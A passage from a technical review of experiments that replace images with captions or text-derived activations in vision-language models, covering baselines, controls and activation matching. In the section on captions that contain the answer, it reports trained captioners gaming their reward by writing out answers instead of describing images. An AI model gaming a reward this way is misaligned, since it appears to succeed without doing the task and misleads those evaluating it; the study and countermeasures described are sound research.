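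The small losses are better evidence than the high R². Benchmarks differ greatly in difficulty, and a hard one lowers scores with both images and captions, so the two sets of scores would correlate somewhat even if the descriptions were mediocre. Measuring how much of the accuracy depended on the descriptions would also require a comparison with the no-image baseline. Still, losses this small suggest that the larger Qwen3-VL models lost ten points partly because of the particular captions or benchmarks in that test.

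### A text-only model reading the captions

Separate-reader tests can compare many kinds of description while keeping the reader fixed. The Vision-Stripping Test, from *How Much Vision Does Multimodal Reasoning Need?*, does this with seven conditions. In six of them, Qwen3-8B, a text-only model, answers from whatever information it gets about the image:

- nothing
- plain text from optical character recognition (OCR), which extracts the words and numbers in an image
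- OCR text along with its layout, tables, formulas and some visual measurements
- a generic caption by Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small VLM
- a caption by the same VLM after it has read the question and the answer options
- a summary that the VLM compiles in up to three steps, in which it can call tools and check their results.

In the seventh condition, the small VLM answers the question directly from the image. These are the scores on three of the six benchmarks, out of 100:

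| Information | MMMU | ChartQA | OCR-BenchV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| Plain OCR text | 44.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| OCR with structure | 50.2 | 15.0 | 35.0 |
| Generic caption | 55.4 | 21.0 | 34.5 |
| Question-guided caption | 51.1 | 29.0 | 50.0 |
| Summary with tools | 63.0 | 33.0 | 52.5 |
| VLM answers from image | 48.3 | 40.0 | 52.0 |

On MMMU, the reader's lead over the VLM may only reflect its size, 8 billion parameters to the VLM's 3 billion.

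On ChartQA, the same imbalance makes the result more convincing, because the model given generic captions was stronger at reasoning and still scored only 21%, about half as much as the weaker model with the chart itself. The 95% intervals, 14% to 30% with captions and 31% to 50% with the image, are wide but don't quite overlap.

Giving the captioner the question raised the score on ChartQA to 29%. It helped even more on OCR-BenchV2, where the score came within two points of the VLM's direct score. The intervals for guided captions and direct answers overlap on both benchmarks, so it's unclear whether a difference remains. Some of the improvement may come from captions that contained the answer, since the prompt asked for exact numbers and labels.

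Plain OCR text scored 0% on ChartQA and 2 on OCR-BenchV2. A list of the numbers in a chart doesn't show which bar or year each one belongs to. Adding the layout and other structured information raised the scores to 15% on ChartQA and 35 on OCR-BenchV2. The captions that worked must therefore have conveyed some of the arrangement as well as the words. For 59% of the ChartQA questions, however, none of the six text conditions produced a correct answer.

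All of these comparisons are rough because the samples are small. The paper reports a sample of 200 questions for ChartQA, but its intervals are about as wide as 100 questions would produce. For MMMU, it reports 500 questions, but the interval for guided captions matches a sample of about 180, and the interval for the summary with tools matches about 100. If the conditions used different questions, that difference alone may explain the apparent drop from generic to guided captions on MMMU.

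A larger question set shows how much the captioner matters. *Perception-Consistency Multimodal Large Language Models Reasoning via Caption-Regularized Policy Optimization* ran its comparison of four captioner sizes on ViRL39K, a collection of visual reasoning questions, with these results for a text-only reader of 8 billion parameters:

| Captioner size (parameters) | 3 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion | 72 billion |
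|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader's accuracy | 66.1% | 70.4% | 75.1% | 75.3% |

The reader gained nine points between the smallest captioner, with 3 billion parameters, and the 32-billion-parameter one, and almost nothing after that. Someone who tested only the smallest captioner would have blamed the loss of those nine points on using text, but better captions recovered them. The remaining errors could come from the reader's reasoning, from details that even the best captions omit, or from wrong reference answers. Calculating recovery from these scores would also require accuracies on the same questions with the image and with no image.

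### Agreement from one token to the next

Replacing an image with a caption might change some tokens in a long answer and preserve others. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) measured something close to this in *TABED*, while trying to make VLMs faster. They used speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes the next few tokens (here, five at a time) and the full model checks them all at once. With the settings they mostly used, the full model accepts the proposed tokens up to the first one that differs from its own choice, then substitutes its own token there and discards the rest.

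The full model, LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters, always received the image. The draft model, with 68 million parameters, received the image, a caption from a third model, or just the text of the prompt. The table shows the average number of draft tokens the full model accepted per block of five.

| Draft model's input | First question | Follow-up question | Unfamiliar tasks with five images |
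|---|---|---|---|
| Image and text | 2.24 | 2.00 | 1.18 |
| Caption and text | 2.29 | 2.30 | 2.09 |
| Text only | 2.23 | 2.28 | 2.05 |

The draft model did best with captions, but it did almost as well with text alone. Many tokens in a VLM's answer, such as those in "The image shows a", are easy to predict from the preceding words, so agreement on them doesn't show whether a caption can replace an image. The averages seem to include the token that the full model supplies itself, since even the worst results stay just above 1. If so, the full model accepted only about 1.3 of the draft's own tokens per block with captions.

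The image helped more on POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a particular object is in a photo. The averages were 2.56 with the image, 2.50 with the caption and 2.31 with text only, so the caption provided about three quarters of the image's gain over text only. This would be expected if captions usually mention the main objects, but the differences are small and come from only 100 questions.

The draft model did poorly with images on the unfamiliar tasks because it can barely use them. On a benchmark for reading text in images, it got 4.8% right with the images and 1.4% without them, compared with 20.7% for the full model. A model this limited will lose little when a caption replaces the image. Lee and colleagues were looking for the fastest way to draft, so they didn't need to know why captions work.

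A more informative test would give the caption to the full model and compare its probabilities for each token with its probabilities when given the image. The ViRL39K paper already computes this difference, but for training. Its method, CapPO, penalizes a VLM when its probabilities differ between the two conditions. Models trained this way should do well on a caption replacement test, so they would be a poor choice for studying ordinary VLMs.

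Replacing an image with a caption can change a model's probabilities even when its answer stays the same. In *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap*, LLaVA became severely overconfident when a detailed description replaced the image. Using a new picture generated from the same description partly corrected this, although the picture could hardly contain more information about the original photo than the description did. Some of the overconfidence must therefore come from receiving text instead of an image, and a test that compares only final answers would miss it.

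### Which kinds of questions survive

Answers survive most reliably when the question needs little from the image, as in much of MMMU, or when it asks about something a captioner would normally mention. Captioners normally mention the main objects in a photo, and current ones also mention how many there are. In 2021, PICa failed to count the giraffes in a photo, but the VLMs in *Seeing Is Not Reasoning* did about as well on CountBench with captions as with images. Answers about printed text can also survive if the caption describes the text's layout as well as its content.

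Answers survive less often when they depend on exact chart values, partly hidden shapes or small details. In *Read Before You Use*, the captions that lost the answer had omitted a small loading spinner or mislabeled it as a gear icon, failed to identify the seeds a video game character was holding, or listed the dates on a whiteboard without mentioning that some were crossed out. A longer caption could have included any of these details, but nothing in the captioner's input indicated that they mattered.

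Fu and colleagues say captions also handle relational and spatial questions badly. Their CLEVR results support this, but their results on SPARKLE-Basic don't. Its questions are about distances between labeled points, which an ordinary caption would rarely state, yet the VLMs did slightly better with captions than with images. Accuracy with the image was 56.5%, so scores near zero can't explain the result. Perhaps the captions described the points' positions unusually well, or perhaps the VLMs judged distances from images so badly that a rough description was no worse.

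Comparisons between benchmarks can't fully separate question type from image type, because charts and photos of headsets differ in many ways. *Query-Dependent Use of Generated Descriptions for Reliable Visual Question Answering* (2026) avoids this problem by asking two questions about the same image, one about the whole scene and one about a detail. Its VLMs kept the image and also received a detailed caption they had written. The caption improved accuracy on whole-scene questions but turned a substantial fraction of correct answers about details into wrong ones.

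Extra text alone didn't have this effect. The researchers also tried neutral filler, a caption of another image and the original caption with its words shuffled, each as long as the real caption. None of these improved the answers about the whole scene, and the two altered captions did no more harm to the answers about details than the filler did. When the real caption was added, the models could still see the image, so they lost answers about details despite having all the information they had used to get them right. A wrong answer in a caption replacement test may likewise come from what the caption says about a detail, not only from what it leaves out.

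## What can keep an answer the same when the caption's content does no work?

A VLM may answer "Three" when given a photo of three cups, and again when given a correct caption instead, without using the number in the caption. For instance, it may get the answer from the wording of the question alone, or answer "Three" whatever the caption contains. Accuracy with the image and with the caption can't rule this out, so the researcher also needs to test the model on other inputs.

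### The question gives the answer away

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested four models that were at the frontier in late 2025: GPT-5.1, Gemini-3-Pro, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They asked the models questions from six benchmarks without the images or video frames, and left the prompts otherwise unchanged. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of the accuracy they had with images. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical benchmarks at the upper end.

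These percentages are accuracy without images divided by accuracy with images (1 minus Visual Dependence), and they partly reflect lucky guesses. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 answered 829 of 1,730 questions (47.9%) correctly without images and 76.0% with them, a ratio of 63%. But random guessing among four options would get 25% right. Subtracting that from both scores leaves 22.9 points without images and 51 with them, so the model kept about 45% of its above-chance accuracy. That is still a lot for a benchmark whose designers had filtered out questions that text-only models could solve.

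A caption that read only "This is an image" might preserve about as many answers as a descriptive one. The control is the no-image baseline, which is most useful when computed for each question. In the invented test from earlier, the model answered 640 of 1,000 questions correctly both with the image and with the caption, and it answered 400 correctly when given neither. If 360 of those 400 are among the 640, only the other 280 preserved answers are evidence that the caption contributed anything.

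The 360 answers are uninformative, but they don't show that the model ignored the image. It could have used the image to reach an answer it would have guessed without it. For this reason, *Mirage Probes* (2026), which labels answers by comparing a model's responses with and without the image, treats the label only as a proxy.

Asadi and colleagues also used the baseline as a filter. They removed every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image, which left 428 questions in MMMU-Pro and 240 of 1,042 in MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark. GPT-5.1's accuracy with images was 61.5% on the full MicroVQA set but 15.4% on the remaining questions, below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options. This is possibly because the filter keeps questions on which the model's guess without the image is wrong, so a model that still relies on that guess when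 shown the image does worse than chance.

The filter also removes many questions that models answer correctly by luck. If three models guessed randomly and independently among five options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, of the questions. Repeating the no-image run with reshuffled options, as *CaptionQA* does, would distinguish questions answered by luck from questions that give the answer away.

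The wording of the no-image prompt also affects accuracy. GPT-5.1 generally did worse when the prompt told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess. On MMMU-Pro, the unchanged prompt gave better results in 23 subjects, worse in 5 and equal in 2. A baseline that asks for a guess may therefore be too low, which would make the caption look more useful than it is. Naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini-3-Pro's accuracy. The safest baseline is the caption prompt with only the caption removed.

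The cues can be hard to notice, so reading through the questions is no substitute for this run. Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions and answers from a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat all the frontier models they tested and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Reading the model's explanations doesn't help much either. On 200 questions about images that didn't exist, the frontier models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. For example, when asked to estimate the size of a crowd, Gemini-3-Pro answered that there were ninety-eight people.

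Accuracy without the image can be much lower on other questions. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (Singla, Garg and colleagues, 2026) tested six smaller open models on questions about 540 images from existing benchmarks. The models got 40% to 69% of the original questions right with the image and only 5% to 9% without it. Both the questions and the models differ from those in *Mirage*, so it's unclear which accounts for the lower baseline, and one study's baseline can't be used for another.

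*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* gives a mathematical reason why a VLM might learn to answer without looking. If A is the answer, V the image and Q the question, the information that the image adds is

I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If the question leaves four equally likely answers and the image settles which is right, the image adds 2 bits. If the question already makes one of two answers 95% likely, the image can add at most 0.29 bits. Under the standard training loss, the best model that ignores images is worse than the best model overall by exactly this quantity. When it is small, training gives the model little reason to use the image. A caption faces the same limit, since it can't remove more uncertainty than the question leaves.

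The problem also affects captioners that learn from a reader's answers. Xing and colleagues point out that when questions leak their answers, the reader can score well even if the caption fits the image poorly, so better captions don't get higher rewards. Their captioner did 1.1% worse on average when trained on 20,000 unfiltered questions instead of 20,000 filtered ones.

### The model wasn't using what the researcher replaced

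Some experiments replace only part of the information available to the model, such as some of the image positions, and the model may be able to answer from what remains. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan and colleagues deleted a random 75% of the image vectors before they reached the language model. LLaVA-1.5-7B's and Qwen3-VL-4B's scores on the object-presence benchmark POPE fell by only about three percentage points. If a researcher had instead overwritten those positions with text-derived activations, most answers would probably have stayed the same even if the activations had nothing to do with the photo.

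Research on latent visual reasoning provides a more direct test. Partway through its answer, a VLM produces a start marker and then generates vectors instead of words. It feeds each vector back in as its next input, typically for 6 to 12 steps, then produces an end marker and resumes writing text. During training, developers push the vectors toward targets computed from a helper image, usually a crop of the region that matters for the question. They hope the model will learn to represent the relevant detail visually.

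Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, replaced these vectors in four such models. They used

- vectors computed from a crop of an unrelated image
- zeros
- random noise
- nothing at all, with the end marker placed straight after the start marker.

The last option also removes the extra steps of computation, which might help a model regardless of what the vectors contain. These are the accuracies, in percent, on V\*, a benchmark of 191 questions about small details in photos:

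| Model | Its own vectors | Unrelated crop | Zeros | Noise | No vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILVR | 63 | 61 | 65 | 60 | 46 |
| LVR | 80 | 81 | 80 | 81 | 81 |
| LanteRn | 72 | 71 | 70 | 70 | 71 |
| Monet | 82 | 79 | 80 | 80 | 78 |

The unrelated crop is the most informative replacement because its vectors resemble those the model processed in training but are irrelevant to the question. Using this crop never lowered accuracy by more than three points.

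ILVR lost 17 points when it had no vectors, but it did slightly better with zeros than with its own vectors. Zeros contain no more information about the photo than an empty space does, so missing content can't explain the loss. An earlier training stage of Monet shows the same problem on GQA, another benchmark. Its accuracy fell from 70.2% to 33.8% with zeros, but only to 69.8% with the unrelated crop. A researcher who tried only zeros would have concluded that the model relied heavily on what its vectors contained. An uninformative replacement should therefore resemble what it replaces as closely as possible.

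Viveiros and colleagues tested whether the models would use better vectors by supplying the target vectors on VisCoT, a dataset that includes the helper images. ILVR and LanteRn gained a percentage point or less. LVR rose from 73% to 77% and Monet from 83% to 86%, but LVR reached 78% with no vectors and Monet reached 85% with zeros, so the correct content can't explain much of either gain.

These results would mean little if the replacements never lowered accuracy in any model. The researchers therefore trained versions of LanteRn that had a reason to use the vectors. In one, they masked the relevant region of each photo but still computed the target vectors from a crop that showed it. This version got 75% right with the target vectors and 59% to 61% with uninformative ones. In another, the model had to work out how a Tetris-like shape would look after a rotation, and the helper image showed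 the rotated shape. Accuracy was 86% with the target vectors and 25% to 30% with replacements, where chance is 25%. So the method does detect reliance on the vectors when a model has learned it. (With the vectors it generated itself, the model solved only 33% of the rotation puzzles. It had learned to use good vectors but not to produce them.)

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space*, made an even cruder change to Monet, using one identical vector at every step and for every question. Accuracy went from 82.7% to 83.3% on V\* and from 71.1% to 70.1% on HR-Bench-4K, which uses high-resolution photos. In the model Mirage (unrelated to the paper of that name), noise with the same mean and spread as the original vectors lowered accuracy only from 77.0% to 76.2%. Values close to zero lowered it to 35.5%, because the model started repeating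 itself.

They then wrote the imagined content out as text. For each helper image in Monet's training data, another model described what the image revealed, such as the words on a sign after zooming in. They trained Monet's base model on about 17,000 of these examples to produce CapImagine, which scored 85.9% on V\*. When a text-only model rewrote CapImagine's descriptions to lead to a wrong conclusion, and CapImagine finished its answer from there, its accuracy fell to 22.5%. On HR-Bench-4K it fell from 74.1% to 24.0%.

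Li and colleagues conclude that the written descriptions have a much stronger causal effect than the vectors. But the two tests aren't equivalent, since Monet received a meaningless vector while CapImagine received an argument for a wrong answer. In a test closer to an uninformative replacement, they trained a version of CapImagine with a single placeholder token in place of each description. It scored 82.7% on V\* and 74.1% on HR-Bench-4K, so the descriptions added about three points on one benchmark and nothing on the other. Training with the placeholder may have let the model find another route to the answer, so the finished CapImagine may still use its descriptions. Still, the results show that a text can change an answer without being necessary for a correct one.

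A model can also ignore a caption when it still has the image. In *Seeing with You*, Miao, Jia and colleagues (2026) trained a VLM to write a caption and then answer from it. When the model also had the image at the answering step from the start of training, it tended to answer from the image and ignore the caption. They therefore withheld the image from that step for the first 40 of 200 training steps. Their larger model averaged 49.6% with this change and 47.2% without it. If a researcher adds a caption and leaves the image in place, an unchanged answer is weak evidence that the model used the caption.

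The control for all these cases is to use something uninformative in place of the caption or the text-derived activations. Replacements deep inside the network need further controls, which depend on the layer.

### The caption already contains the answer

Suppose a question asks how much a company's sales rose between two years on a chart. The caption "Sales were 40 in 2019 and 55 in 2021" leaves the subtraction to the reader. With the caption "Sales rose by 15", the reader only has to copy the answer. Both captions lead to the same answer, but in the second the captioner did the reasoning, so the result doesn't show that the reader can reason from a description.

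Miao and colleagues call this answer shortcutting. Their captioner sees the question and earns a reward when the answering step gets it right, so the easiest strategy is to write down the answer. To prevent this, they use

reward = (1 − leak) × accuracy of the answers

where leak is 1 if a separate language model judges that the caption gives the answer away, and 0 otherwise. A caption that leaks the answer earns nothing, even if every answer based on it is correct.

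In *Reasoning-Aligned Perception Decoupling for Scalable Multi-modal Reasoning*, Gou, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a captioner by rewarding it whenever a text-only reader answered correctly, and the captioner began to solve the problems instead of describing the images. The share of its outputs that contained a valid caption fell rapidly. They then subtracted 0.1 from the reward when the reader was right but the output contained no caption, and that share stayed above 95% for the first 150 steps.

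This penalty only ensures that there is a caption. An output that describes the chart and then adds "so sales rose by 15" would avoid the penalty. The leak check is stricter, but it is inconclusive for counting questions, where an accurate description includes the answer.

Readers do seem to rely on the captioner's attempted solution when they have it. In one comparison, Gou and colleagues computed rewards by giving the reader that solution along with the caption. The trained system then averaged 49.5% on seven benchmarks, compared with 53.2% when the reader had only the caption during training, and 50.5% before this stage of training. The researchers attribute the poor result to the reader relying on the attempted solution, which made the reward a bad measure of the caption.

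Both teams trained their captioners to produce correct answers, so leaks are probably less common with an ordinary captioner. Showing an ordinary captioner the question doesn't reliably help. Gou and colleagues found that, before training, plain captions worked better than question-guided ones, as in the MMMU-Pro results above.

The control is a caption written without access to the question. *Momentum-Coupled Rubric Adaptation for Detailed Image Captioning* (2026) uses such captions on five benchmarks, with a text-only model answering from them. If accuracy is lower than with question-guided captions, the cause may be that the caption omits a needed detail, rather than that it no longer gives away the answer. To tell these apart, a researcher could keep the question-guided caption and delete only the statement of the final result. In the sales example, the caption would still give 40 and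 55. This works only for questions that require at least one reasoning step from the description to the answer, which excludes most simple counting questions.

### The answer doesn't depend on the evidence

A model may need the image and still not base its answer on the object it is asked about. Lan and colleagues took POPE questions about objects that were in the photo, so the correct answer for the original photo was always yes. They then blacked out the object's pixels, blacked out the whole rectangle around it, or had an image generator replace it with something unrelated. The table gives each model's percentage of yes answers.

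| Model | Original photo | Object blacked out | Rectangle blacked out | Object replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97 | 87 | 71 | 63 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96 | 83 | 59 | 50 |
| InternVL3-8B | 97 | 80 | 57 | 37 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96 | 90 | 74 | 35 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99 | 94 | 84 | 34 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93 | 75 | 44 | 27 |

Blacking out only the object's pixels leaves its outline, which may be enough to identify it. Covering the whole rectangle around the object hides the outline, but yes can still be a reasonable guess. If the rectangle covers a player's hand in a photo of a baseball game, there may well be a glove underneath. Replacing the object is a stronger test because the image then shows something else in its place. The correct answer should now be no, if the edit worked and there isn't another glove in the photo. Every model still answered yes at least 27% of the time after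 the replacement.

The no-image baseline would not have revealed this problem. Without an image, the models were 50% to 57% accurate on POPE, close to the 50% expected from guessing. They clearly needed the photo, but they used it partly to identify the kind of scene it showed.

The effect also depends on the benchmark. On MME, which includes a wider range of visual tasks, the share of yes answers fell from 74–85% with the original photos to 20–45% with the rectangle covered.

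Lan and colleagues also measured how strongly the models favored yes, using the margin

Δ = log p(yes) − log p(no)

which is positive when yes is more likely. At a margin of 4, yes is about 55 times as likely as no. At 0.5 it is only 1.6 times as likely, but the model still outputs "yes". All three edits reduced the margins, though they stayed well above those with no image.

Captions can produce the same kind of error. A model given the caption "A batter waits at home plate" may say there is a glove in the picture, although the caption doesn't mention one. If the original photo contained a glove, the answer counts as preserved.

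One control is a mismatched donor, which here means the caption of a different image. *Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts* (2026) uses this control and three others to test models that use a caption to help outline diseased regions in medical images. Besides the correct caption, each model receives the uninformative phrase "a medical image", the caption of another image, the correct caption with one attribute deleted, and a caption with only that attribute left. The same controls would suit question answering. In the cups example, deleting "three" tests whether the number is necessary, and keeping only "three" tests whether it is sufficient.

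Randomly mismatched captions need checking because some may still give the correct answer. One of the medical datasets had only 191 distinct captions for 2,113 test images, so 230 images received a "mismatched" caption identical to their own. In a counting test, two different photos may both show three cups, so a caption from one could give the right answer for the other. The researcher should take the mismatched caption from an image with a different correct answer.

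The donor should also be similar in other respects. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* pairs each question with the correct image, a blank one, a wrong image from the same domain (another chest X-ray, for example) and an image from a different domain. Before they were trained to decline such questions, the models treated the three invalid inputs as valid evidence in 45% to 88% of cases. After training, they no longer did this with the blank image, and the remaining failures were concentrated on wrong images from the same domain. For a question about cups, a caption about a different table with five cups is harder to recognize as wrong than one about a mountain lake, which would be as easy a test as the blank image.

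A more precise control changes only the fact in the correct caption that decides the answer, such as changing "Three white cups stand on a wooden table" to "Five white cups stand on a wooden table". The number in the caption determined the answer if the model now answers "Five", but not if it still answers "Three". Changing "wooden" to "glass" instead is a useful comparison because the answer should stay the same.

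This edit can't detect every problem, though. If a caption ends with "so the answer is three" and the researcher changes it to "five", a reader that merely copies will also answer "Five". A test needs the control that fits each explanation it wants to exclude:

| Explanation for the preserved answer | Control | Result that supports the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The question gives the answer away | The same prompt with neither image nor caption, compared question by question | The model still gives the same answer |
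| The model wasn't using the replaced part | An uninformative replacement that resembles the original | Accuracy stays about the same |
| The caption already contains the answer | A caption written without the question | Accuracy falls, and missing details don't explain the loss |
| The answer doesn't depend on the evidence | A mismatched donor with a different correct answer, or a caption with one decisive fact changed | The model keeps its original answer |

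## How can a description be turned into activations that fit image positions?

When a caption is in the prompt, the model assigns each token a position and computes its activations as usual. To replace the photo's activations with the caption's, an experimenter has to decide which vector goes in each image position. If the caption for the photo of three cups has 40 tokens, their activations have to fill 576 image positions in LLaVA-1.5 or 256 in Gemma 3. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 has 256 because it averages 4,096 patch vectors down to a 16-by-16 grid.

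There is no set rule for matching caption tokens to image patches. "Cups" corresponds to three separate groups of patches, "table" to perhaps half the photo, and "three" to no patch in particular. Text and image activation vectors also differ in length and direction.

Position codes cause a further problem. Most current language models encode position within attention by rotating vectors through an angle that depends on their place in the sequence. A copied activation therefore gets the position code of its new place. Qwen's recent VLMs give each image position a row and a column number, so the activation for the word "left" could get the code for the right edge of the image.

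### Methods that need no training

Let t₁ to t_n be the caption's activations at some layer, and h₁ to h_m the image activations at the positions to fill. The simplest method copies the caption in order:

h_i ← t_i, for i = 1 to n

The arrow means that the vector on the right overwrites the one on the left. In LLaVA-1.5, 40 tokens would fill the top row of the 24-by-24 grid and two thirds of the second row. The other 536 positions would still contain the photo, and the model could probably answer from those, since LLaVA lost only about three points on POPE when 75% of its image vectors were missing. Repeating the caption until the grid is full removes the photo, but "three" then occurs 14 or 15 times. Either way, the method destroys the connection between a position and what was there in the photo. It also keeps a weakness of the caption's activations. Each activation can draw only on its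 own token and earlier ones, so in "Three white cups" the activation at "Three" contains no information about cups.

Another option is to average the caption's activations and put the result everywhere:

h_i ← (t₁ + … + t_n) / n, for every i

This destroys word order and all differences between positions. Attention takes a weighted average over positions, and a weighted average of 576 identical vectors is that same vector. The copies can receive more attention, but they can't add information. The model would have to get the number from that one vector, in which the activation at "Three" has a weight of 1/40.

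How much this matters depends on how many of the caption's activations contain the information. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) averaged a text-only model's activations over windows of different widths and had another model describe the results. In versions of the model trained to keep a secret word, the word could be recovered mainly from activations at the start of the reply, and wider windows made this steadily harder. When the model made up a fact, signs of this were present throughout the passage, and averaging made them easier to find until the window extended beyond the passage. By analogy, averaging a caption's activations would probably preserve "kitchen" better than a number that occurs once.

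A more selective method gives each image position the caption activation most similar to the vector already there:

h_i ← t_j, where j maximizes cos(h_i, t_j)

Here cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Patches over a cup would ideally get "cups" and patches over the tabletop "table". The method discards any detail of a patch that no word in the caption expresses, such as a chipped handle. It also lets information from the photo back in. A photo of three cups produces three clumps of "cups", which the model could count even if the caption never mentioned a number. One control would be to arrange the same words according to a photo with a different number of cups.

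Some VLMs normally use a similar step. *Decoupling Vision and Language* (2026) describes models that replace each patch vector with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook. *Beyond Text* (2024) translated images into tokens from a language model's own vocabulary, which the unmodified model could then use to answer questions about the images. So a limited set of vectors can be enough for some visual tasks, but these systems choose from a whole codebook or vocabulary, while a caption offers a few dozen vectors at most.

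The methods so far leave the text vectors themselves unchanged. An average offset moves them into the region where image vectors normally lie:

t′ = t + (μ_I − μ_T)

where μ_I is the mean of many image activations at that layer and μ_T the mean of many text activations. Subtracting the offset recovers the original vector, so this step destroys nothing. It doesn't solve the problem of 40 tokens and 576 positions, though, and it corrects only the average. Suppose "cup" differs from the average word in one direction, while a picture of a cup differs from the average picture in another. Adding the offset would then give a vector in the right region that doesn't mean "cup" there.

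### How similar are the two kinds of vector?

Nearest-vector matching and offsets both depend on how similar image and text activations already are. Krojer and colleagues measured this similarity with LatentLens, their method of comparing image activations with stored text activations. They ran nearly three million short captions through each language model and stored activations from eight layers, keeping up to 20 examples of each token per layer. For each image position, they found the five stored vectors with the highest cosine similarity. GPT-5 then judged whether any of the five corresponding words fitted the image patch at that position.

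The judge was lenient, accepting words for something visible in the patch, a related idea or something elsewhere in the photo. It agreed with human annotators 84% of the time. About 12% of positions passed in a model whose projection had trained for only 100 steps, which gives a rough floor for comparison with the 68% average across the 15 VLMs. LLaVA-1.5 averaged between 55% and 62%, but two larger models, LLaVA-NeXT-34B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B, averaged only 33% to 35%.

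Having a fitting word nearby doesn't make a vector close to that word. In several of the models, at layer 16, the similarity between an image vector and its best match tended to be either about 0.15 to 0.2 or about 0.35 to 0.4. If we may stretch or shrink the text vector freely, the share of the image vector's squared length that it can reproduce is

share = cos²

which is 16% at a similarity of 0.4 and 4% at 0.2. Even with millions of stored vectors to choose from, the best substitute would miss at least 84% of such an image vector by this measure. Part of what it misses may be a component that all image vectors share, and an offset would restore that part.

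The text activations that best match an image vector also often come from a different layer. Image vectors that have just entered the language model resemble text activations from its middle layers, typically layer 8 or 16, more than they resemble bare word embeddings. Krojer and colleagues call this the Mid-Layer Leap and found it in all six ready-made VLMs they tested, though in Qwen2-VL-7B the leap was only to layer 4. One likely reason is that the image encoder has already combined information from across the photo, whereas a word embedding is the same in every sentence. So word embeddings fit image positions at the input less well than middle-layer text activations would.

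Length is a separate problem. In the nine VLMs that the team trained, image vectors were longer than text vectors, often by a factor of 10 to 100. Each layer normally rescales its input before computing an update, but it adds the update to the original, unscaled vector. An update as long as the vector itself, and perpendicular to it, turns it by 45 degrees. The same update turns a vector 100 times as long by about 0.6 degrees. A text vector placed in an image position at its original length would therefore change much faster from layer to layer than the image vector it replaced. The remedy is to rescale it:

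t′ = L · t / ‖t‖

where ‖t‖ is the length of t and L a typical length for image vectors at that layer. Using the exact length of the vector being replaced would bring in a little information from the photo.

The difference in length may also help explain why image vectors in these models change so little. By layer 4, text vectors often had a similarity below 0.4 to their starting point, while image vectors mostly stayed above 0.8 until the middle layers. Krojer and colleagues attribute the small change in image vectors to the processing they have already had in the encoder. The language models in this comparison were frozen. But in Qwen2-VL, whose developers trained the language model on images too, the similarity of image vectors to their starting point fell from 0.96 to 0.10.

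Replacing the three-layer projection with a single matrix hardly affected the share of interpretable positions, so the conversion from encoder to language model can be very simple. Training the projection only to answer "top" or "bottom" when asked where an object was, instead of to write captions, lowered that share from 72% to 38%. The resemblance to words evidently depends on training the model to describe images. Two models that differed only in random seed shared an average of 2.5 of the five nearest tokens, so a replacement based on nearest vectors would put partly different words in the same positions of the two models.

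LatentLens compares vectors as they are. Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, subtracted the averages first, which makes their study a more direct test of whether an offset could work. For a word such as "Jupiter", they computed

word vector = activation(word) − average over 100 other words

and for an image, a weighted average of

patch activation − average patch activation of a plain gray image

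with more weight on patches near the center and patches already similar to the word. They then started from a gray image and adjusted it in 600 steps until its vector pointed as nearly as possible in the same direction as the word's. Left alone, such a procedure tends to find meaningless patterns that happen to produce the right numbers. To prevent this, they built the image from components at many resolutions and applied random shifts and noise. Finally, they asked GPT-5, which had played no part in making the image, what was in it.

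They did this for over 100 words at seven layers of Gemma 3 4B. At layer 1, GPT-5 recognized more than 50% of the images for animals, 70% for seasons, 50% for activities and 30% for celebrations. It recognized almost none of the images for famous people and nationalities at any layer. The search may have missed suitable images, so failures are hard to interpret and these rates are a lower bound.

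The successes also call for some caution, because GPT-5 got a hint about the category, and without it only the animals were reliably recognizable. The hint matters most for seasons, where a guess would be right a quarter of the time. Some of the images also contained the written word, and the researchers didn't count how many. A picture of the letters "Jupiter" shows that the model connects a printed word with the same word as text, but it is little evidence about whether a photo of the planet has a similar vector.

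A check with ordinary photos avoids this problem. In Gemma's early and late layers, the vector for "apple" was more similar to photos of apples than to photos of oranges, and the reverse held for "orange". Between about layers 15 and 22, both words were more similar to white noise than to either kind of photo. The synthesized images also became unrecognizable at layers 15 and 20. InternVL3-8B did not show this pattern in the animal category, the only one tested. An offset might therefore work at layer 5 of Gemma but fail at layer 18, and in another model it might work at both depths.

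These results contradict earlier studies that placed the alignment of images and text in the middle or late layers. *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* also found word-like information in image vectors as soon as they enter the language model. The disagreement is partly due to the tools used. The logit lens, for example, uses the output layer's vocabulary and works best near the output. Image and text vectors can also be similar in one sense but not another. They can lie far apart on average, which is one form of the modality gap, while the vector for "cup" still differs from the average word vector in roughly the same direction as the vector for a picture of a cup differs from the average picture vector.

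That makes offsets plausible for single, concrete concepts. But Wybitul and colleagues combined all of an image's patches into one vector, so their method can't show which vector a particular patch should get. It also doesn't show whether later layers would process a shifted word as they process an image.

### Words in eight image positions

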